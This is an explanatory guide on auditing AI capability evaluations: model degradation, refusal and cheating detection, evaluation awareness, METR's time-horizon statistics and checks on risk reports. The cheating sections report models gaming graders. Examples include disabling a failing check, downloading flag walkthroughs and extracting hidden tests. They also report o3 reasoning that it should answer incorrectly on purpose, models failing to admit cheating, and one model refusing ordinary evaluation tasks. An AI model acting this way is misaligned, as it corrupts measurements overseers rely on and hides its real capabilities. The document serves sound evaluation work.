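When a low score comes from a fault in the program that extracts answers, the evaluator can correct the program and rescore the saved answers without a rerun. Verma used three programs to extract the final number from the same saved answers, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%.

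### Degraded copies of a model

Companies that run models for others often compress them by storing their numbers with fewer bits (*quantisation*). They also choose the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on mathematics questions varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. Safety results can also depend on the engine, as the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards varied by 8.9 points.

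Compressing a model more does not always change its results more. *HindsightBench* (2026), a test of whether knowledge of later events affects a model's decisions in tasks set in the past, compared one model at 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit precision. All three results for the 8-bit version held at 4 bits, but one did not hold at 16 bits. Evaluators therefore need to keep the precision constant and report it, rather than assume that a particular version is close enough.

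An evaluator can detect a degraded copy of a model by sending the same prompts to it and to the developer's own service. *Token Arena* (2026) uses a fixed set of 1,024 prompts and compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to each next token. It converts the difference into a score, with 100 for identical copies, and flags anything below 95 as quantised or modified.

If the provider does not reveal these probabilities, the evaluator can compare answers question by question. Suppose the original and another copy answer the same 1,000 questions, and only the original is right on 60 of them while only the other copy is right on 20. The other copy's average is only 4 points lower. But if the two were equally good, those 80 questions would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

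Some of a model's answers change even when the model has not degraded. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) therefore includes comparisons between runs that in theory should give the same results, such as running the same command twice or using different hardware. An evaluator can do the same to find out how much variation is normal.

### Refusals

One of the nine models in AISI's review refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually entered its apologies into the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded these apologies as wrong answers, so someone who saw only the score could have concluded that the model lacked skill. AISI's researchers first noticed the refusals when they read a selection of failed attempts. They then compared the lengths of all the logs and found that many of this model's logs were about 800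 messages long and consisted almost entirely of refusals.

Other models stopped working on the task more gradually. They produced a statement that the task was impossible, a request for the user's help or a summary of their progress, and then stopped using their tools. One message abandoning the task began with "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration".

If a model refuses tasks, its developer can usually supply a version without safeguards for a rerun, and an outside evaluator can ask for one or try other prompts. If the model still refuses, the evaluator should report the refusals separately and limit its claims to the tasks the model attempted. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks the model had not attempted.

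### Answers found online and other cheating

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish between *solution contamination*, in which a model gets hold of the answer, and *grader gaming*, in which its output satisfies the grader without accomplishing the task. Both leave traces in the log. CAISI found that GPT-5 had downloaded a published walkthrough of a Cybench hacking challenge, searched it for text formatted like a flag and submitted the result. In a bug-fixing test, OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to repair a program that failed one of its own checks, but disabled the check instead.

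CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* argues that a solution the evaluator did not intend makes the measurement less valid, whatever the model's intent. Evaluators therefore do not need to establish whether the model knew it was breaking a rule.

In at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, the model succeeded by using answers it found online. These cases were too few to change the score much, but the effect can be larger. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%.

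Unsuccessful cheating was much more common. Every model tried to guess the flag in at least one Cybench challenge, but none succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend counting a behaviour separately in passed and failed attempts. Cheating in failed attempts does not inflate the score, but it is still evidence of how the model behaves.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators discard cheating attempts if they are rare and automatically mark them as failures if they are common. This is easier to defend if the instructions stated the rule that the model broke. CAISI found that its Cybench prompts had no instruction against looking up flags. It has rewritten several prompts, taken its coding tests offline and limited internet access in its hacking tests to installing software and visiting approved websites.

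Reviewers have to examine what the model did as well as what it wrote, because asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating either.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. The log sometimes contains the cue that reveals the test. Dubois and colleagues report that in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark". An evaluator can remove such a cue and rerun the test.

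The log may also contain the model's reaction to the test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would be penalised, and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". A low score from such an attempt is weak evidence of how much physics the model knows.

If a model never mentions being evaluated in a log, that is only weak evidence that it did not recognise the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated in 11.0% of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in only 2.3%. But when AISI asked them afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

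Donnelly and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity could reveal that it recognises a test when it doesn't say so. They trained a model to print the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, and not to mention this in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. The symbol is also an imperfect label for recognition. Without a special prompt, the model never printed it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, although the original model had mentioned being evaluated in 14% of its reasoning there.

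Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In one experiment, adding or removing remarks about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. Another experiment found at most small effects on models' answers. For now, evaluators should report how often models mention a test, but should not treat a low rate as proof that the result will carry over to ordinary use. Excluding the attempts with such remarks would not help much, because attempts in which the model recognised the test without saying so would remain.

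### From a trial run to a signed decision

A trial run of a few dozen attempts usually exposes common faults, such as a missing tool or a limit that is too low. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation uses a small set of development tasks to choose the software that connects the model to its tools and to fix spurious failures before moving on to the main tasks.

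The evaluator then compares the model's performance with known scores. The International Network recommends using the exploratory set for this, but suggests that the set might have only 2 to 5 items, which is too few. If a faulty set-up reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the model would still answer at least four of five questions correctly about a third of the time. A few hundred questions from a public benchmark would be more informative, if the evaluator uses the same provider and settings as in the real test.

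After the full run, people should read three groups of logs:

- **Failures**, especially on tasks that nearly every model failed or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones.
- **Surprises**. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking for successes in very few steps, attempts that stopped near a limit, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.
- **A random sample** of the rest, including ordinary successes, because the other groups contain only the kinds of problem that someone thought to look for.

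A random sample can easily miss problems as rare as the successful cheats on Cybench, so evaluators also need automated scanners that cover every log.

A simple scanner searches for key words. Dubois and colleagues looked for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but missed refusals that were worded differently. An LLM scanner can recognise more varied language. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes an LLM scanner that gives several models the log, the original score, the intended solution and examples of what does and does not count as cheating. Each model returns a confidence from 1 to 10 and identifies the relevant messages by number. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, after people had confirmed the successful ones.

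Evaluators should test the scanner against human labels on both flagged and unflagged logs, because checking only the flagged ones would not show what it missed. Dubois and colleagues built a refusal scanner that agreed almost perfectly with human labels on 400 logs. But a single researcher supplied the labels, and the team later refined the definition of a refusal and checked it on the same logs. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing on logs that were not used to refine the scanner.

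Refusals are also easier to recognise than faulty tasks. When Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find faulty tasks from the logs of τ-Bench Airline, it found 23 of the 25 that they had identified by hand, but wrongly flagged 12 others. People also disagree about which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had checked the same 50 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41. People therefore have to read what a scanner flags and decide what each flag means.

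METR makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 in total. The attempts could finish in about a day if nothing broke, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Several people check the flagged attempts and agree on any new scores.

Finally, someone who did not carry out the run should sign a decision to accept the score, accept it with a stated limitation, or reject it. The record should list the logs people read, the scanner's error rates, and every attempt the team reran, excluded or rescored, and why.

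The signatory should check that the team did not rerun only the failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts. If the team repeats every failed attempt once, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%, with no change in the model. If a fault justifies a rerun, the team should repeat every attempt the fault affected, including the successes.

### Recording how the run was done

To repeat a run, another team needs a record of:

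- the exact model version, the provider, the date, and whether safeguards were on
- for a model on the evaluator's own computers, the numerical precision, the inference engine and its version, and the hardware
- the temperature (which controls how random the output is), any random seed, the reasoning effort, and the limits on tokens, steps and time
- the full prompts, the tools, and the version of the agent software
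- the versions of the test and its code, the list of items, the number of attempts at each, and the environment's configuration, including internet access
- the grader's version and settings, including any judge model, its prompt, and the program that extracts answers
- for each attempt, its purpose, the reason it stopped, the numbers of reasoning and answer tokens, and any errors

Researchers often leave out some details of how they ran their models. In the survey by Pape and colleagues, only about 36% of the papers that ran models locally and released no code named the inference engine.

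Repeating a run from a complete record may still produce different outputs. The International Network warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because providers process requests in batches. When Verma changed a single component of one engine, the text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts. Reviewers can use a second run to test whether the score is repeatable, but they need the original logs to establish what happened in the first run.

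### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on how cheating is treated. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

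METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest estimate is more than 20 times as long, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts did not resolve the discrepancy, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

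However an evaluator scores cheating, the result doesn't show how often the model could have succeeded honestly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 successes by cheating. It scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so its true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, or below 40% if reviewers missed some cheating.

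Suppose a developer has promised to add extra safeguards if a model scores 60%, and the model reaches that score only when cheating counts as success. If the developer decides how to count cheating after seeing the scores, it can choose whether it has to add the safeguards. The plan should therefore define cheating, name the people who will judge disputed cases, and state how their verdicts affect the score.

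Publishing both scores, one counting cheating as failure and the other counting it as success, also lets readers see whether the rule matters. If the developer's threshold were 30%, the model in the example would exceed it either way. The two scores are useful for different purposes. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a shortcut in a test may not predict success elsewhere, which is a good reason to count it as a failure when measuring programming skill. But an agent that can extract hidden files may be dangerous because it can do so, and someone assessing that risk should not ignore the successes it gained that way.

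METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That evidence was reasonable but weaker, since OpenAI had supplied the scores and a past trend cannot rule out a sudden jump. A rerun with the loopholes closed and clearer instructions would be more informative, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat.

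## Verifying the statistical analysis

After evaluators have decided how to score every attempt, including those in which the model cheated, a program turns the passes and failures into a result. Anyone can check a simple pass rate by hand, but METR's time horizon is harder to check because it comes from a curve fitted to the results. A faulty program can still produce a believable number. METR corrected a mistake of this kind in March 2026.

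### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's test at the time had 228 tasks, mostly in software, which take people anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. Each AI model attempts each task several times. METR (2026) explains the statistical model that it fits to the results, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and the program estimates h and β for each AI model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch model again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that each AI model also has its own slope.

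METR uses the same curve to calculate an 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Setting the chance of success to 0.8 gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose two models both have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but the first has a slope of 0.6 and the second has a slope of 0.8. The first model's 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^1.67, or about 1.2 hours, and the second's is 12 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 2.1 hours. A small error in the slope can therefore change the 80% horizon a lot even when the 50% horizon is correct. The lower slope is realistic, since METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6.

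The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. One of the researchers behind the time horizon, writing for METR, points out that doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. METR kept the curve simple partly to make it easy to understand and partly because it had too few tasks to estimate more than a couple of extra parameters.

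### The penalty on the slope

METR meant to choose the h and β that made the observed passes and failures most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. Until 3 March 2026, its program did something slightly different. It maximised

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²

The second term is a penalty that grows with the slope. Statisticians often add penalties to stop a program from fitting noise, but this one pulled every slope towards zero, which made every curve too flat.

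A flatter curve raises a strong model's 50% horizon because most of the tasks are shorter than that horizon. Suppose the data show only that a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, and its 50% horizon has to be extrapolated from that. The horizon is 11.3 hours with a slope of 0.8 and 20.2 hours with a slope of 0.6. A flatter curve lowers a weak model's horizon because most of the tasks are longer than that horizon. If a model passes 20% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is about 11 minutes with a slope of 0.8 and about 6 minutes with a slope of 0.6.

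The real error was smaller than in these examples because a model's results on all the other tasks also constrain the curve. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the old figures were up to 25% too high. The error had also made every model's 80% horizon too low. METR fixed it by changing the 10 in the formula to 100,000, which keeps the penalty in the code but makes it negligible.

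### Mistakes and defensible choices

METR then looked for other parts of the analysis that could change the results, and published what it found.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Remove the slope penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Fit another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Exclude public tasks | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
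| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% is possible |

Only the first row corrects a *coding mistake*, which makes a program do something other than what its programmers intended. Once they find the mistake, they have no reason to keep the old result. The other rows change *defensible choices*, on which competent analysts could disagree. Most of these choices had larger effects than the mistake.

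The choice of curve matters because AI models occasionally fail very easy tasks. Suppose a model with a 12-hour horizon fails a one-minute task. With a slope of 1, the chance of that failure is 1 in 721, but with a slope of 0.6 it is 1 in 53. A single such failure therefore makes the flatter curve much more plausible. METR showed this effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This strictly improved its performance but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Curves that are less sensitive to such failures are a reasonable alternative. Across all the reasonable methods METR tried, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

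Excluding public tasks is also defensible, since a model may have seen them in training. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five AI research tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench account for nearly all of the difference. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at one of them, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never did. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. If the successes are genuine, excluding them discards good evidence about long tasks, which are scarce. *How to game the METR plot*, an outside critique, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models available when it was written, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a horizon.

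Pulling the slopes towards zero was a mistake, because METR had no good reason to do it, but pulling them towards their average made the curves better at predicting results they had not been fitted to. The predictions kept improving as METR pulled harder, until every AI model had the same slope.

Evaluators should correct mistakes regardless of how the corrections change the score. Where more than one choice is defensible, they should choose in advance, as with the rules on cheating, and report how much the main alternatives change the result. Otherwise, a developer that wanted a lower time horizon for Opus 4.6 could call the inclusion of public tasks an error and "correct" the estimate from 12 hours to 7.

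### Simulated data with a known answer

Nobody knows a real model's true time horizon, so METR's real data can't directly reveal that an estimate is too high. An evaluator can get round this by inventing a model whose horizon is known:

1. Choose a horizon and a slope, such as 12 hours and 0.6.
2. Use the formula to calculate the invented model's chance of passing each task in the test.
3. Draw passes and failures at random with those chances.
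4. Run the analysis program on the results and see whether it recovers 12 hours and 0.6.
5. Repeat with new random draws.

A single repetition would probably not have exposed the penalty. If chance alone can move an estimate by a factor of two in either direction, an estimate of 15 hours instead of 12 would not stand out. But over 100 repetitions, chance would move the average by only about 7%, so a 25% overestimate would be obvious. The evaluator should also count how often the program's 95% confidence interval contains the true horizon. If only 80 of the 100 intervals contain it, the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

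The invented models have to include very strong and very weak ones. The penalty had less effect on the 50% horizons of models in between, so a simulation with a one-hour horizon might have passed the check despite the penalty.

A program that passes this test can still give wrong answers on real data, because the simulated data follow the formula perfectly and real models don't. To find out how much that matters, the evaluator can simulate a model that breaks the formula's assumptions, for example by failing 1% of all tasks regardless of length. If the estimated horizon changes a lot, the problem is the choice of curve, not the code.

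### Independent reimplementation and released data

In an *independent reimplementation*, a second person writes the analysis program from the written description, without looking at the first program, and runs it on the same data. Maximum likelihood normally gives one best fit for this curve, so two correct programs should agree on h and β to several digits. If the results had differed by 20%, both programmers would have looked for the cause. METR doesn't explain in its note how it found the penalty, but this check would very probably have caught it.

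The second programmer should use different statistical software where possible. Some popular packages penalize large slopes by default, and two programmers who use the same package and overlook that setting will get the same wrong answer. A reimplementation can't find errors in the written method or the data, because both programs rely on the same method and data.

METR publishes its analysis code and the results of its runs, so outsiders can verify the analysis too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI models. They confirmed METR's finding that a shared slope predicts better, which it did on 11 of their 12 measures.

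Outside analysts can make mistakes too. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used a different statistical model and concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. It assumed that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, whereas a random task of that length may be much harder. METR researchers replied that their curve comes closer to describing a random task, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length, and the analyst withdrew the claim about METR's method. The disagreement about the numbers remained. For the latest AI model in the data, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and the outside estimate was 5 minutes. A statistician working with METR had also built a third statistical model, which roughly doubled METR's figures for recent AI models.

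The released data also omit individual human times, giving only an average for each task, so outsiders can't fully check one of the weakest parts of the analysis. According to METR, only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more had times measured from people completing them, and the other 26 times were estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. Without more data, it was impossible to test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make the recorded times for those tasks too short, which could distort the apparent speed of AI progress.

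### Comparing alternative models

Fitting several curves shows how much the result depends on the choice of curve, but not which curve is best. To find that out, METR used *cross-validation*. For each family of similar tasks, it fitted each curve to the other families and measured how well the curve predicted the results for the family left out. Leaving out whole families is important because a curve fitted to one task can easily predict the result of a near-copy.

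Nguyen and Fithian used a similar method to test whether tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer, as METR's formula assumes. They found that this holds over most of the range, but that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Letting the curve bend improved its predictions and moved some estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals, whereas estimates from METR's alternatives had generally stayed inside them.

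The same question arises whenever the test changes. Nguyen and Fithian warned that the same relationship is not guaranteed to hold for tasks longer than those METR had. A month later, METR added new tasks, including far longer and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a section of robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

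### A score on this test or on tasks of this kind

An error bar that is correct for one claim can be wrong for another. NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), gives separate methods for benchmark accuracy (on the questions in the benchmark) and generalized accuracy (on all questions of that kind).

For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator must also allow for the chance that other questions would have been easier or harder. METR's data give an idea of how large each source of uncertainty can be. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

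Suppose a test has 90 tasks divided this way, and the model has a 50% chance of passing each task in the mixed group. Its expected score is 50%, and the 95% margins of error are approximately as follows.

| Attempts at each task | Margin for these 90 tasks | Margin for tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.0 points | ±10.3 points |
| 6 | ±2.4 points | ±8.8 points |
| 100 | ±0.6 points | ±8.5 points |

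More attempts can make the first margin, for the score on this test, arbitrarily small, but they hardly change the second, for the ability. To halve the second margin, the evaluator needs four times as many tasks. If an evaluator ran 100 attempts and reported 50% ± 0.6, that margin would be right for the test but far too narrow for the ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of METR's repeated attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent at the success rates their baseline curve predicted.

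NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, warns that the usual formula (the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions) makes the error bars too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions in the test. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all questions of that kind. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed test even when the evidence is too weak to say which is better at that kind of question in general.

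NIST also demonstrates a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. Using simulated data and the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, Keller and colleagues found that its scores were similar to those from simple averaging, and its error bars for generalized accuracy were narrower. The method requires more assumptions, and its narrower error bars are trustworthy only if those assumptions are roughly right.

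Separating the variation within questions from the variation between them can also reveal differences that an average conceals. Some of the models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. When a question was repeated, their performance was more consistent on the tables than on the fallacies, but it varied more from one table question to another. More attempts at each question would therefore do the most to make the fallacy average more precise, while the table average would benefit most from additional questions.

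METR's error bars are of the broader kind. Its program repeatedly draws random samples of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts, and calculates the horizon each time. This keeps related results together, whereas the audit code described earlier separated edited questions from their originals. But the samples contain only tasks that METR already has, so the error bars don't cover kinds of work missing from the test.

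### Mistakes inside the confidence interval

METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, so an error of 25% fits inside them. One could argue that the mistake was harmless because careful readers already knew the horizon was uncertain by much more than 25%. The METR researcher who wrote about the time horizon's limits had "no idea" whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

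This argument is wrong because the interval allows only for chance, which can push an estimate either way, while the penalty pushed every strong model's horizon up. Suppose the 95% interval runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate. If the estimate is systematically 25% too high, the interval contains the true value only about 90% of the time, and the chance that the whole interval lies above the true value rises from 2.5% to 9%. Adding tasks could make this worse, because it would narrow the interval but may not remove the systematic error. With four times as many tasks and the same error, the interval would contain the true value only about 76% of the time.

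Wide intervals can also hide real differences. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect, with intervals that overlapped almost completely. But when METR compared the results task by task, o3 and GPT-4o both did significantly better in Vivaria. The intervals were wide mainly because they allowed for a different choice of tasks, which is irrelevant when both runs use the same ones. To find out whether a software change matters, evaluators should compare results task by task rather than check whether the new score falls inside the old interval.

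Errors that each fit inside the interval can also add up. Most of the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. When it both excluded the public tasks and adjusted for errors in the human times, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure.

How much a mistake matters depends on what people use the result for. Horizons doubled about 7.5 times from GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours). Overstating Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% adds only about a third of a doubling, which changes the estimated rate of progress by about 4%. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

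Errors matter more when a decision depends on a single model. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a 50% horizon above 12 hours. A model with a published horizon of 14 hours would need them, but a 20% correction would lower its horizon to 11.2 hours, below the threshold. That error would have been on the side of caution, because the model would have received safeguards it didn't need. If the promise had concerned the 80% horizon, which the penalty made too short, the same line of code could have left a model without the safeguards it needed.

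## Checking risk reports and safety cases against their evidence

People who write a risk report or safety case can overstate what a correct time horizon shows. They turn dozens of results into statements, then combine the statements into one judgment about risk. Reviewers have to trace that judgment back through the statements and results to the logs.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot take over a company network". *Evidence* is a test result, a log or some other record. An *argument* is the reason the evidence makes the claim believable.

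Writers most often leave out the argument, because it seems obvious to them. Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks in a hacking test, and its developer concludes that it cannot take over a company network. The developer has to argue that the tasks were no harder than a real attack, that the model tried to complete them, and that the set-up worked. Each of these further claims needs its own evidence, so a safety case branches like a tree.

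In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic bases its case about *misalignment* on eight numbered claims. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It has four subclaims. Two are that such misalignment is unlikely, based on experience with earlier models and on the company's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of how the model behaves. The other two are that it is somewhat unlikely, based on experiments with training designed to cause trouble and on a review of the training the company actually used.

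All four subclaims are weaker than the claim they support, which is legitimate if they are separate lines of evidence. For example, a reader might start with even odds that the model has hidden misalignment. If two of the lines each favour a sound model by 4 to 1 and the other two by 2 to 1, each line alone would leave a 20% or 33% chance of hidden misalignment. Together they give odds of 4 × 4 × 2 × 2, or 64 to 1, which leaves a chance of about 1.5%. But the odds can be multiplied only if the lines do not share a weakness. If all four depended on behavioural tests that the model could recognise, together they might be little better than the best single line, leaving the chance near 20%.

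### Tracing one claim back to its source

A *traceability table* lists everything that links a sentence in a report to its raw evidence. The example below comes from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that those tests could no longer establish an upper limit on its ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) contains enough detail to fill in most of the table.

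| Link | What it is for this claim |
|---|---|
| Report sentence | No participant believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold |
| Table cell | The survey summary in Section 3.4 of the report |
| Analysis version | The count after follow-up; in the first count, 5 of the 16 gave a more alarming answer |
| Run log | The 16 sets of answers and the follow-up messages to five people; METR received only summaries of the follow-ups |
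| Item version | Whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software |
| Known defects | One of the five never directly answered; the lowest available answer was "<50% chance"; the report omitted the word "modest" |

The version of the analysis behind a test score can matter just as much. For example, a developer who quotes METR's time horizon for Opus 4.6 needs to state whether METR calculated it before or after the March 2026 correction.

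The table lists the report's sentences, so reviewers can use it to find sentences without evidence but not results the report omits. They also need a list of the experiments that gives, for each one, where the result appears in the report or the reason for leaving it out.

### Six checks, in order

The mechanical checks come first, because nobody should spend a week debating what a number implies if the number is wrong.

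Reviewers begin by recomputing every number. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, so fifteen people, not sixteen, had said that the model was unlikely to meet the threshold. The difference is small, but the missing answer belonged to one of the five people who had first given an alarming answer. METR had also overlooked this two months earlier, when it wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise from later correspondence with Anthropic. Recomputing the figures in the published summary would not have revealed the mistake.

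Next, they compare the wording with the evidence. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A person who put the chance at 45% and a person who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 such answers would not justify calling the risk "very low", as Anthropic did. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. A smaller mismatch is that the report left out the word "modest", so its claim extended to larger improvements that the survey did not cover.

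The third check is for omitted results. In a separate report on sabotage, Anthropic wrote that "0 of 16" participants thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR compared this with the Opus 4.6 system card, in which Anthropic had disclosed that three participants first called this likely and two thought it already possible. The sabotage report omitted these initial answers, which came from almost a third of the participants.

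People can also omit results without knowing they exist. Anthropic found three break-ins when it first searched its hacking tests, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the first search had missed, which included an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and the search found no further cases as serious. Recomputing every number in the first announcement would not have revealed the omission, because the missing transcripts were not in the data.

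Reviewers then confirm dates and model versions. METR's review of the February report covers Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR published it in May, after Anthropic had introduced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in April, so readers could mistakenly cite it as reassurance about that model. Press reports need the same check. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the announcement of the three break-ins to June, but Anthropic made it on 30 July.

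The inference is worth testing only after these checks. Reviewers assume that every number and word is right and ask whether the conclusion follows. METR found two gaps in the February report's inference that even a perfect survey would not have closed. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that it is one. It also treated the absence of full automation as sufficient for its conclusion. METR objected that AI systems could run all the experiments while people chose the direction, and that this could speed up progress dramatically.

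The last check is whether the report records dissent. Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied more risk. Anthropic said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had pressured them strongly.

Following up only with people who gave alarming answers can bias the count, even if nobody pressures them to change their answers. Suppose six of the 16 people believe that the model meets the threshold and ten do not, but two people in each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The first count is six alarming answers, which is the correct number because the errors cancel out. If the developer then talks only to the six people who gave those answers, it corrects two misreadings and reports four. To avoid this bias, it would also have to contact the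 people who gave reassuring answers, or at least a random sample of them, and publish the counts from before and after the follow-up.

### How doubt accumulates

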